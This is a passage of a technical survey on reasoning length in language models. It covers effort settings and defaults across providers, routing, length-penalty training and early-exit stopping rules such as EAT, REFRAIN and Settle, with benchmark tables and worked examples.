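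The paper also reports that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule. These figures don't fit the paper's definition, under which accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions for which some prefix of the trace gave the right answer. That share is 76.6% for full traces, and stopping the same traces earlier can't increase it, but accuracy and the harmful rate under the five-step rule add up to 82.7%. The fall in accuracy is safer evidence that the rule failed.

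A comparison between two models gives a milder result. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose whether to reason, wrote traces half as long as VL-Rethinker's with almost the same accuracy. Its harmful rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. But the models were trained differently, so trace length may not explain the difference.

### How much of the hindsight gain is available

In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared choosing when to stop a model's reasoning in hindsight with a rule that a real system could use. For the first, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at every sentence boundary in traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, and used the answer key to pick the best stopping point. This raised accuracy by 8% on average across mathematics and tool-use tests and used 72% fewer thinking tokens. The practical rule, which has no answer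 key, stops the reasoning when the end marker is nearly as probable as the most likely next word.

| Test | Full trace | Best stopping point in hindsight | Practical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 95.3% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 86.7% | 63.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.5% | 93.3% | 59.2% |

On AIME 2025, stopping at a point chosen in hindsight raised the score by 20.8 points, while the practical rule lowered it by 13.3. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the rule kept the score on that test at 68.3% but saved only 4.3% of the thinking tokens.

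The hindsight results don't fully support Song and colleagues' conclusion that many failures come from overthinking rather than inability, because the method also gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model has no good reason to prefer option B or option C, and its forced answer switches between them as the trace goes on. If B is right and the trace ends on C, the hindsight method records a right answer that the model later changed, even though a rule without the answer key could do no better than pick one of the two at random. Longer traces also contain more prefixes, and so more chances to be right at least once, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged more than 370 steps.

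Caldarella and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found harmful overthinking in 24% of cases with free-form questions and 11% with multiple-choice ones. If random guessing explained the effect, it should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. This is good evidence against purely random guessing, but a model can also waver between two or three plausible answers to a free-form question.

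The hindsight score is therefore an upper bound for any rule that chooses where to stop within the same trace. A system that could reliably check each answer, for example by running tests on a program, could come close to that bound. Without such a check, nobody knows how much of the gain a system could achieve. Caldarella and colleagues say that their method is not deployable and leave a practical version as an open problem.

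### Effort settings on web research

Most users of commercial models can't choose the point at which a model stops reasoning, but they can choose an effort setting. In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, Mühlbacher (2026) compared settings on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding datasets and checking facts. Mühlbacher works for FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents. For three of the four leading models tested in February 2026, higher effort cost more and gave equal or lower scores. Mühlbacher attributes this to the tasks, which depend more on finding information than on reasoning about it, and to models with larger budgets doubting good early findings and following up marginal sources.

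A follow-up that month found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.5 points from high effort. In *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini*, Mühlbacher (2026) concluded that only Anthropic's latest generation benefited from more reasoning. FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard shows that newer models have made that conclusion out of date.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low to high |
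|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4% | 55.3% | $0.24 to $0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 to $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 50.2% | $0.24 to $0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 54.0% | $0.23 to $0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 47.9% | $0.10 to $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 47.8% | $0.09 to $0.23 |

The leaderboard gives no margins of error for these scores. Two points is about three of the 169 tasks, so the declines for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance, though the increase in cost is clearer.

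Forcing a search agent to continue, known as budget forcing, may have a different effect from raising its effort setting. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* reports that budget forcing helped search agents at first but lowered their performance when overused. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) cites an earlier search benchmark on which higher effort settings often improved performance but used more tokens.

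### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can also fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) gave models four attempts at each of 113 programming tasks and counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Every model lost at least one task with every increase in effort. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from high to extra-high effort, it gained 7 tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85.

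Some of these losses would occur even if effort made no difference. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will fail four times in a row about 24% of the time. If each of Sonnet 5's 19 changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time. The result is therefore not firm evidence that extra-high effort made the model worse, but it is also no reason to pay for that effort.

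### Where higher effort still pays

The largest recent gains from longer reasoning are on long tasks that current models often fail. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.6 at low effort, 49.6 at medium, 55.5 at high and 59.5 at extra-high. The GPT-6 models also improved with each increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did best at medium. Qwen has a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Longer reasoning fills that window sooner, and Qwen accounted for all 65 runs that ran out of context.

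Reasoning also helps with larger versions of the same problem. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems of increasing size. Going from no reasoning to low effort added 20.6 points. Medium and high effort stayed almost perfect up to size 1,024, where low effort had become less reliable. At size 2,048, even high effort reached only 94% accuracy on the original wording and 65% on a logically equivalent one.

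A model that already does well has less to gain from longer reasoning. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models choose which meaning a word has in a sentence, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.6 points from 95.0%, and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's by 7.3 points from 77.0%. But weak models don't always benefit. On the scientific tasks in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen 3.8 reasoned at length but performed poorly.

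Higher effort may matter most when an agent can't check its work. The software company Latitude tested Claude Opus 5 on programming bugs at five effort settings. When the agent could run tests, it fixed the bugs in all 18 runs at every setting, and the highest setting cost 1.9 times as much as the lowest. On one bug where it couldn't run tests, it succeeded in 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 of 13 runs as effort rose. The author had published a prediction that scores would peak at a middle setting and then fall.

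In the failed runs, the agent diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewrote a file it should have left alone. At the highest setting, failed runs used a median of 10,535 tokens, against 8,282 for successful ones. So even where a higher setting helped, an unusually long run was more likely to have failed. These results come from a single bug, and the token counts for failed and successful runs overlapped.

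Some agent tasks benefit little from longer reasoning. On the computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), where agents had at most 20 steps, Claude Opus 5 completed 23.5% at low effort and 25.2% at high effort, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model reached the step limit in only 0.5% of high-effort runs, so the limit doesn't explain the small difference.

In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents on 180 spatial tasks, raising Claude Opus 5's effort from low to maximum increased its success rate from 35.0% to 50.6% and its cost per task from $10.47 to $19.21. The extra $8.74 per task for 15.6 percentage points works out to about $56 per additional success, so maximum effort is better than low effort only if a completed task is worth more than that. The step from high to maximum effort was the least efficient, using about 17,200 extra output tokens per percentage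 point gained, compared with about 6,400 for the step from low to medium.

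## How deployed models are told how hard to think

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer named reasoning levels, such as "high", but the levels share no common scale. Two models set to "high" may do very different amounts of reasoning. With some models, the setting also changes how much the model searches and checks.

### Levels and defaults

The table shows the settings for recent models as of November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Effort*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Google Cloud's documentation.

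| Model | Levels | Default | Can a developer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low, medium, high, extra-high, maximum | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | None, and the same five | Medium | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low, medium, high, extra-high, maximum | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same five | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same five | High | Only the reasoning before its first action, at high or below |
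| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The same five | Medium | Yes, at high or below |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Low, medium, high, extra-high | High | No level for it |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Low, medium, high | Medium | No level for it |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low, medium, high | Medium | No level for it |

Neither GPT-6.2 Sol nor GPT-6.2 Astra accepts the "none" setting. On models that do, OpenAI recommends it for jobs where delay matters most, such as voice conversations and classification.

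Anthropic says that Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at the low effort setting, may skip it on simple queries at medium, and almost always reasons at high. Some Gemini models have a "minimal" level that usually means no reasoning, but Google warns that they may still reason briefly on complex tasks.

The same level can also mean different things on successive models from one company. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high, and that it recalibrated the levels again for Sonnet 5.5. It therefore advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models. OpenAI similarly suggests that developers moving to GPT-5.6 try their old setting and the one below it.

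OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work before returning a single answer. The customer pays for all the tokens at the usual rate. A developer can combine pro mode with any effort level the model supports.

### Why token budgets gave way to levels

With Anthropic's older control, the token budget, developers had to choose a number before the model had seen the problem. The best number can vary several-fold between easy and hard questions in the same set, as the MATH-500 results showed. It also varies within an agent's work, since planning a task may need long reasoning while confirming that a file has been saved needs almost none.

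Under Anthropic's replacement, adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to reason, and the effort setting makes it more or less likely to do so. A developer can also influence the decision by adding an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message. Anthropic recommends changing the effort level first, because the effect of such phrases depends on their exact wording.

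Google made a similar change in November 2025, when Gemini 3 replaced numerical thinking budgets with levels. With Gemini 2.5 models, developers could set a budget in tokens, from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or let the model adjust the amount itself. Even when developers set a budget, the model could use more or fewer tokens.

Reasoning levels give the developer less control over the cost of a request. Anthropic and Google still offer a hard cap on output. However, Google notes that the cap does not change how the model plans its reasoning, and recommends lowering the level to save money.

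Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can cost money. Providers store the processed form of a long prompt so that they can reuse it at a lower price, which is called prompt caching. Anthropic inserts the effort level into the prompt, so changing it can make the stored copy unusable. Some newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI accept a new level for later messages while keeping the stored copy, so an agent can use high effort to plan and low effort for routine steps.

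### Effort as thoroughness

Anthropic's effort setting affects every token Claude generates, including its calls to software tools. At lower effort, Claude makes fewer calls, combines several operations into one and starts work without first explaining its plan. At higher effort, it tends to do more research and checking. Hallie (2026), who works for Anthropic, writes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the setting controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before returning to the user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

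Effort level could change how a model handles a contradiction. At low effort, a model reviewing the expense report might check the hotel rate without adding up the items, and so miss the mismatch. Hallie reports that Claude at low effort tends to ask for context rather than spend tokens working something out, so a model that did find the mismatch might be quicker to ask the employee for help. At high effort, the same model would be more likely to open the receipts and try to fix the total.

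Effort affects the length of the answer less consistently. Anthropic lists visible text among what effort controls, but also says that effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten those of Opus 5. It tells developers to ask for a shorter answer in the prompt. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes a verbosity setting for GPT-5.5 that makes answers shorter or longer independently of the reasoning effort.

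Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, argues that this makes Claude's control different in kind from those of OpenAI and Google, which he says mainly set an upper bound on reasoning. His company, FutureSearch, ran Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort with instructions to research each question thoroughly, which the model appeared to ignore. Medium was the lowest effort level at which it followed the instructions on when and how to search the web. A developer who switched from another company's model to Claude at the same effort level could therefore get less thorough research from the same instructions.

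Google's own description partly supports this contrast. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes the new levels as controlling the maximum depth of reasoning. The contrast with OpenAI is weaker because OpenAI's setting also affects what the model does. OpenAI warns that high effort on GPT-5.5 can lead to unnecessary searching, particularly when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point. Mühlbacher's evidence is an observation from one set of tests on one model, with no count of how often the model ignored its instructions.

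### Routing between fast and slow modes

A system can also set the amount of reasoning before the model starts. A router is a program, often a small model, that reads each request and sends it either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it said that its router considered the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, whether tools were needed, and any explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals including when users switched models by hand and whether answers were measured to be correct.

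If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens on only one expense-report request in five and answers the rest without reasoning, the average cost per request is 0.8 × $0.016 + 0.2 × $0.076 = $0.028. This is 63% less than the $0.076 it would cost with reasoning on every request.

But a router has to estimate difficulty from the request alone. The expense report looks like simple arithmetic, and the error in the total only shows up when someone adds the items. A router could easily send it to the fast model, which would have to detect the error with little or no reasoning. A model that controls how long it reasons can start, find the mismatch and keep going.

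GPT-5's launch also showed how much users can depend on a router they don't control. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". After complaints, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

### How a model learns to follow a setting

An effort level works because the model is trained to respond to it. Hallie explains that Claude receives the level in the request, alongside the prompt, and that Anthropic trained Claude to behave differently at each level. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models work similarly, but the level is set by a line such as "Reasoning: high" in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

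Published research shows how such training can work. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck taught a small model to reason for a requested number of tokens:

1. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000.
2. The model wrote a trace and an answer.
3. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus a penalty for missing the requested length.
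4. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to update the model.

If *n* is the requested length and *l* is the actual length, the reward is

*R* = 1(correct) − α · |*n* − *l*|,

where 1(correct) is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 points. A right answer that misses by 1,000 tokens therefore scores 0.7, still well above a wrong answer of exactly the requested length, which scores 0.

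This reward teaches a model to follow the user's number, so the user still has to know how much reasoning the problem needs. A simpler reward subtracts a penalty for every token and leaves the model to find the best length:

*R* = 1(correct) − λ · *l*.

Here λ is the price of a token during training. Setting it too high can teach the model to give up on hard problems.

### When a length penalty teaches a model to give up

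Suppose a model can answer each problem briefly or reason about it first. On an easy problem, it is right 70% of the time with a 200-token answer and 95% of the time with 1,000 tokens. On a hard problem, it is right 5% of the time with a 200-token answer and 45% of the time with 10,000 tokens. The table gives the average reward for each choice under a mild and a strong penalty.

| Problem and response | Chance of being right | Reward at 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Reward at 0.06 per 1,000 tokens |
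|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 200 tokens | 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| Easy, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Hard, 200 tokens | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Hard, 10,000 tokens | 0.45 | 0.250 | −0.150 |

Under the mild penalty, the model scores highest by reasoning about both problems. Under the strong penalty, it scores highest by reasoning about the easy problem and making a brief guess on the hard one. Training with this penalty would push its accuracy on such hard problems from 45% towards 5%. A developer who tested only easy problems would see shorter traces and no loss of accuracy.

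The change happens where the penalty for the extra tokens equals the gain in accuracy. On the hard problem, 9,800 more tokens raise the chance of a right answer by 0.40, so the limit is 0.40 / 9.8, or about 0.041 per 1,000 tokens. On the easy problem, 800 more tokens raise it by 0.25, so the limit is 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31 per 1,000 tokens. Hard problems reach their limit first because each percentage point of accuracy takes more tokens.

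Giving up is sometimes correct, and the penalty on reasoning is too strong only if it exceeds the true price of that reasoning. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, 1,000 tokens cost $0.02, so a penalty of 0.06 per 1,000 tokens is correct for a user who values a right answer at about $0.33. For a user who values it at $5, the correct penalty is 0.004, and the model should make the full attempt. Training with a single penalty treats both users as if they valued a right answer equally.

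Even a very small length penalty can cause trouble if the model gets every attempt at a problem wrong. A common training method, which DeepSeek used for R1, has the model attempt each problem several times, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose four wrong attempts use 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and the division cancels out the penalty's size, so the adjusted scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The training then favours the shortest failure, although the model may need longer attempts to find a solution.

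Arora and Zanette avoid this in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) by penalising length only when the answer is right. They compare each right answer's length with that of other right answers to the same problem, so answers to hard problems don't lose points for needing a long trace. If the largest possible deduction is 0.4, every right answer earns at least 0.6. The serious attempt in the example would then earn at least 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 on average, and the brief guess at most 0.05. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 model with a length reward that never gives a wrong answer points for being short. It introduced the reward gradually because applying it early could slow training.

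### Matching the length to the difficulty

*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge the difficulty of a problem and adjust its reasoning accordingly. It has two stages of training:

1. The model learns from examples that begin with a tag marking the problem as easy or hard. Easy problems have short responses, and hard ones have long responses.
2. The model then practises with reinforcement learning. It earns points for right answers, for difficulty tags that match its own success rate over several attempts, and for brevity on easy problems.

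In the second stage, difficulty depends on the model's current ability, so a problem can change from hard to easy as the model improves. After training, the model normally chooses the tag itself, but a user who wants a quick or careful answer can supply it instead.

Huang and colleagues compared AdaCtrl with a model that had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but without the difficulty-based control.

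| Test | Reduction in response length |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.04% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 62.05% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.14% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.06% |

They also report that accuracy improved. Savings were large on easy problems and small on hard ones, which is the pattern a good control should produce. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward did not achieve that pattern for their larger model.

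All four tests are in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and measure the success rate that AdaCtrl's tags depend on. That rate can't be measured this way for tasks such as reviewing a contract. The model also chooses its tag at the start of the response, so like a router it can misjudge a problem whose difficulty appears only later. A system can correct for this by monitoring the trace as the model writes it.

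### Who should choose the amount

No one party has all the information needed to set the right amount of reasoning. The user usually knows best how much the answer matters and how soon they need it, while the model has the most information about the problem once it has started work.

This is a reason to let users state a preference and leave the details to the model. Hallie recommends setting effort as a general preference rather than choosing it for each task. Users also tend to misdiagnose failures. Hallie suggests raising the effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, but switching to a more capable model if Claude had the relevant information, clearly tried and was still wrong.

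Unlike most users, a developer can measure accuracy and cost at each reasoning level on a large sample of similar requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend. But the developer normally pays for the tokens while the user bears the consequences of a wrong answer, so the developer may choose too little reasoning unless users notice and complain.

The provider sets the default, and many people never change it. Hallie says that Anthropic's default lets Claude scale its token use to what most people would want to spend. The provider's own interests also depend on how it charges. Longer reasoning brings in more revenue when customers pay per token, but adds to the provider's costs when they pay a fixed subscription. At list prices, a subscriber who sent 500 requests like the expense report each month would use $8 of computing without reasoning traces and $38 with traces of 3,000 tokens. The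 provider's actual cost is probably lower, but it has the same incentive to shorten the traces. Competition limits both incentives, since customers can compare the cost and quality of finished work.

Sam Altman said in August 2025 that the share of free ChatGPT users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. That December, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had removed ChatGPT's automatic model router for users on its free and cheapest plans and made a fast model their default, though they could still choose a reasoning model manually. The change reduced OpenAI's costs and suited people who preferred quick replies, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

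In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort level in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users complained that the quality of the work had fallen. Anthropic reversed the change in April and, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), called it the wrong trade-off. It also found two unrelated faults that had lowered quality in the same period, so the complaints don't show how much of the decline came from the lower default.

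Defaults can also change when a developer moves to a new model. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's earlier models defaulted to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. GPT-5.5 later returned to medium. A developer who moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without naming a level goes from high to medium. Opus 5.5's scores at those two levels differed by 5.9 points on Argo-Bench. Anthropic advises developers to set the level explicitly, but the people who use their products may have no way to see which level the developer chose.

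## How a system decides that the reasoning is finished

Software that runs alongside a model can end a reasoning trace before the model would, which researchers call early exit. The software computes a signal from the reasoning so far and acts when that signal crosses a threshold, usually by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker so that the model answers.

The simplest rule stops the reasoning after a set number of tokens, so every question gets the same budget. Many other rules use trial answers, which the software gets by making the model answer from a copy of its reasoning so far. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-32B. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model must work out how old the elder will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109.

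| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, so a rule that stopped it at 512 would have saved about half. A rule that stopped as soon as two trial answers agreed would have returned 99, the elder's present age, after 128 tokens.

### Entropy after the end marker

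Trial answers take extra tokens. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use a cheaper signal, the model's uncertainty about the single token that would follow the end-of-reasoning marker. They measure it by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. The rule works as follows:

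1. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning.
2. The software appends the marker to a copy of the prefix and computes the entropy *H* of the next token.
3. It updates a moving average, *M* ← (1 − α)*M* + α*H*, and then a moving variance, *V* ← (1 − α)*V* + α(*H* − *M*)².
4. If *V* is below a threshold δ, the model has to answer. Otherwise it writes another paragraph.

The published version also corrects *V* for having started at zero. With α at 0.2, which worked for most problems, the variance mainly reflects the last five readings. Suppose the average *M* is 0.30 and the variance *V* is 0.010 when the entropy drops to 0.10. The average falls to 0.26 and the variance rises to about 0.013. If the threshold is 0.001, the model continues. If every later reading is 0.26, the variance shrinks by a fifth each time and takes 12 more paragraphs to fall below the threshold.

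The rule used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than a fixed token limit on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, without lowering accuracy. It performed about as well as a rule based on the model's confidence in a five-token trial answer, and it needs only about as much computation per check as generating one token.

A second model can check whether the reasoning is finished if it can read the trace. A model with 1.5 billion parameters worked as a monitor for one with 70 billion. A small Qwen model running locally and monitoring Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its full trace, would have saved at least a minute on each of three AIME problems. Current Claude models do not show their full traces, so a customer could not use the method with them.

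The rule works badly on problems the model can't solve. On many GPQA questions the entropy never settled, and the model used all 10,000 tokens it was allowed. Wang and colleagues therefore report GPQA savings only for questions the model eventually solved, which nobody could identify in advance. They also expect the signal to be weaker for tasks such as programming, where the first token after the marker carries little information about a long answer.

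### Detecting redundant reflection

A rule can also look for signs that the model is going over old ground. REFRAIN, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stop When Enough*, ends the reasoning when three conditions hold:

- An earlier step contains a provisional answer, with a phrase such as "the answer is".
- The current step contains a word or phrase from a list that signals self-checking, a change of strategy, uncertainty or a second look at earlier work.
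- The current step is similar in meaning to an earlier one, with a similarity score of at least τ.

To get the similarity score, a small language model turns each step into a list of numbers, and the software measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The best value of τ differs between tasks, so REFRAIN adjusts it from question to question with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. It picks the value of τ with the highest total of

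average recent reward + *C* · √(2 log *t* / *n*),

where *n* is how often the recent record includes that value, *t* is the number of questions so far, up to a limit, and *C* is a constant. The second term is large for values the system has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them. After each question the reward is

*R* = (the model's average probability for its answer tokens) − λ · *L* / (average *L*),

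where *L* is the number of tokens used and λ sets the penalty for length.

| Test | Qwen3-8B accuracy, full trace to REFRAIN | Tokens saved | gpt-oss-20B accuracy, full trace to REFRAIN | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2% to 94.5% | 35.9% | 91.7% to 94.4% | 44.7% |
| MATH-500 | 91.4% to 91.2% | 39.0% | 80.8% to 84.2% | 35.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.1% to 84.0% | 54.2% | 83.0% to 81.7% | 43.8% |
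| GPQA Diamond | 53.5% to 60.1% | 21.5% | 34.9% to 41.9% | 33.3% |

The savings are large throughout. The gains on GPQA Diamond amount to 13 and 14 questions out of 198.

Comparisons with rival methods are less reliable, because a stopping rule's score evidently depends a great deal on how researchers implement it. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, scored only 51.2% on MATH-500 when Sun and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B. *SETTLE* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) reports that DEER scored 94.8% on the same test with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

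Because REFRAIN works without an answer key, its reward measures the model's confidence rather than whether the answer is right. The bandit could therefore settle on a threshold that produces confident wrong answers. The rule could also cut off a useful check. Suppose a model reviewing the expense report writes that the answer is $1,420, then writes "Wait, the items add up to $1,240". If that step closely resembles an earlier one that listed the same items, REFRAIN could end the reasoning as soon as the contradiction appears.

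### Stopping signals already in the model

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already have the information they need to stop reasoning, but that ordinary text generation uses it poorly. In one example, a model reached the right answer in 500 tokens, then wrote another 452 before ending its reasoning.

The evidence comes from a search over several traces. The software keeps four unfinished traces, tries the eight most probable next tokens for each, and keeps the four best of the resulting 32. A trace counts as finished when the end marker appears among its eight candidates. One version ranks traces by the average log-probability of all their tokens, and the other by the probability of the newest token alone. The table shows results for 100 problems from MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

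| Method | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| Search ranked by newest token | 79% | 1,712 |
| Search ranked by whole trace | 92% | 2,213 |

When wider searches ranked candidates by the whole trace, the end-of-reasoning marker consistently ranked first when it first appeared. Its probability as the next token could still be fairly low, which would explain why ordinary sampling often continues the reasoning instead.

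These token counts cover only the trace the search returns. Four traces of that length take nearly 9,000 tokens, almost three times as many as ordinary sampling, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from searching more widely rather than from stopping at a better time. Huang and colleagues turned the search into a practical method, SAGE, which extends each trace by a whole reasoning step at a time. They then used SAGE's traces in reinforcement learning to train the model to write shorter traces in a single attempt. They report that this raised accuracy and shortened traces on six mathematics benchmarks.

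The probability of the end marker alone is a very weak sign that reasoning is finished, which qualifies the claim that models know when to stop. Brown and colleagues compared prefixes of equal length and tested whether this probability was higher where the model had reached a right answer and would keep it. An untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So if the model has a usable signal, it is probably in the probability of the whole trace.

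### Training the end marker

Settle, the method that Brown and colleagues developed, trains the end marker to carry that information. It prepares the training data from finished traces:

1. The model writes 1,000 traces on 50 mathematics problems.
2. The software picks up to 40 points in each trace and gets a trial answer at each one, and another at the end.
3. It labels a point "stop" if the trial answer there and every later one match the answer at the end. Otherwise it labels the point "continue".

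In one trace, a model answering a question about a pie chart first gave the right answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It then changed to 106 and later returned to 107, which it kept from 1,573 tokens onwards. Settle labels only the points in that final stretch "stop".

Training then raises the probability *p* of the end marker at the "stop" points and lowers it at the "continue" points. It does this by reducing a loss of −*w* log *p* at each "stop" point and −log(1 − *p*) at each "continue" point. A larger *w* makes the model stop sooner. A second penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. Without it, the trained model mostly repeated the end marker or left out the answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03%.

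After training, the model decides while writing when to stop, without trial answers or monitoring software. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

| Test | Accuracy, original to Settle | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% to 94.7% | 39.9% |
| GSM8K | 95.1% to 94.5% | 43.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% to 70.4% | 36.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% to 55.9% | 13.2% |
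| AMC 2023 | 93.4% to 90.8% | 35.6% |
| Minerva | 48.2% to 44.5% | 49.1% |

When cut off at 4,096 tokens, the original model used slightly more tokens on MATH-500 than Settle did and reached only 87.7% accuracy. When Brown and colleagues instead trained the model to copy the same traces, shortened at the first "stop" point, its accuracy was about six points lower than Settle's at the same length.

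Settle saves less time when the machine is busy. With one request at a time, the median wait fell from 13.25 seconds to 7.66. With 32 requests at once, Settle finished the whole set of problems only about 7% sooner.

The accuracy losses on AMC 2023 and Minerva show that the right strength of training varies between tasks. A developer who checked only MATH-500 would expect to lose half a point, but would lose nearly four points on Minerva.

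### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Settle's labels depend only on how the model's answers compare with each other. If a model gives the same wrong answer from start to finish, every label is therefore "stop". Brown and colleagues defend this by arguing that the rest of the trace would have used tokens without correcting the answer. That is true of the recorded trace, but the model might have found the mistake in a longer trace or a second attempt.

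A rule that checks trial answers while the model is still reasoning also can't determine whether later answers will agree. In the question about ages, 99 looked stable after two trial answers, but then the answer changed. Waiting for more answers to agree reduces this risk but uses more tokens. In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, even requiring five matching steps lowered accuracy by about two points.

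An answer can also stay the same because the model never examined the part of the problem that would change it. A model that copies the stated total from the expense report will answer $1,420 at every point in its trace. Its trial answers agree, its confidence is high and its entropy is low, but none of these signals shows whether it has added up the items.

### Setting the threshold from a permitted error rate

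Any of these rules will sometimes stop too soon, so the person who sets the threshold is choosing an error rate, usually without knowing what it is. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) shows that different signals need very different thresholds to reach the same error rate. It proposes that users state an acceptable error rate and let a statistical procedure find the threshold.

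To define error, Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly with its full trace but gets it wrong because the system stopped it early. For example, a rule that stops at 256 tokens loses the question about ages. The risk *R* of a stopping rule is the share of all questions that it loses.

Stopping early can also rescue an answer that the model would later have spoiled. If *G* is the share of questions rescued in this way, then

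accuracy with the full trace − accuracy with early exit = *R* − *G*.

Since *G* can't be negative, a limit of 5% on *R* also limits the fall in accuracy to five percentage points.

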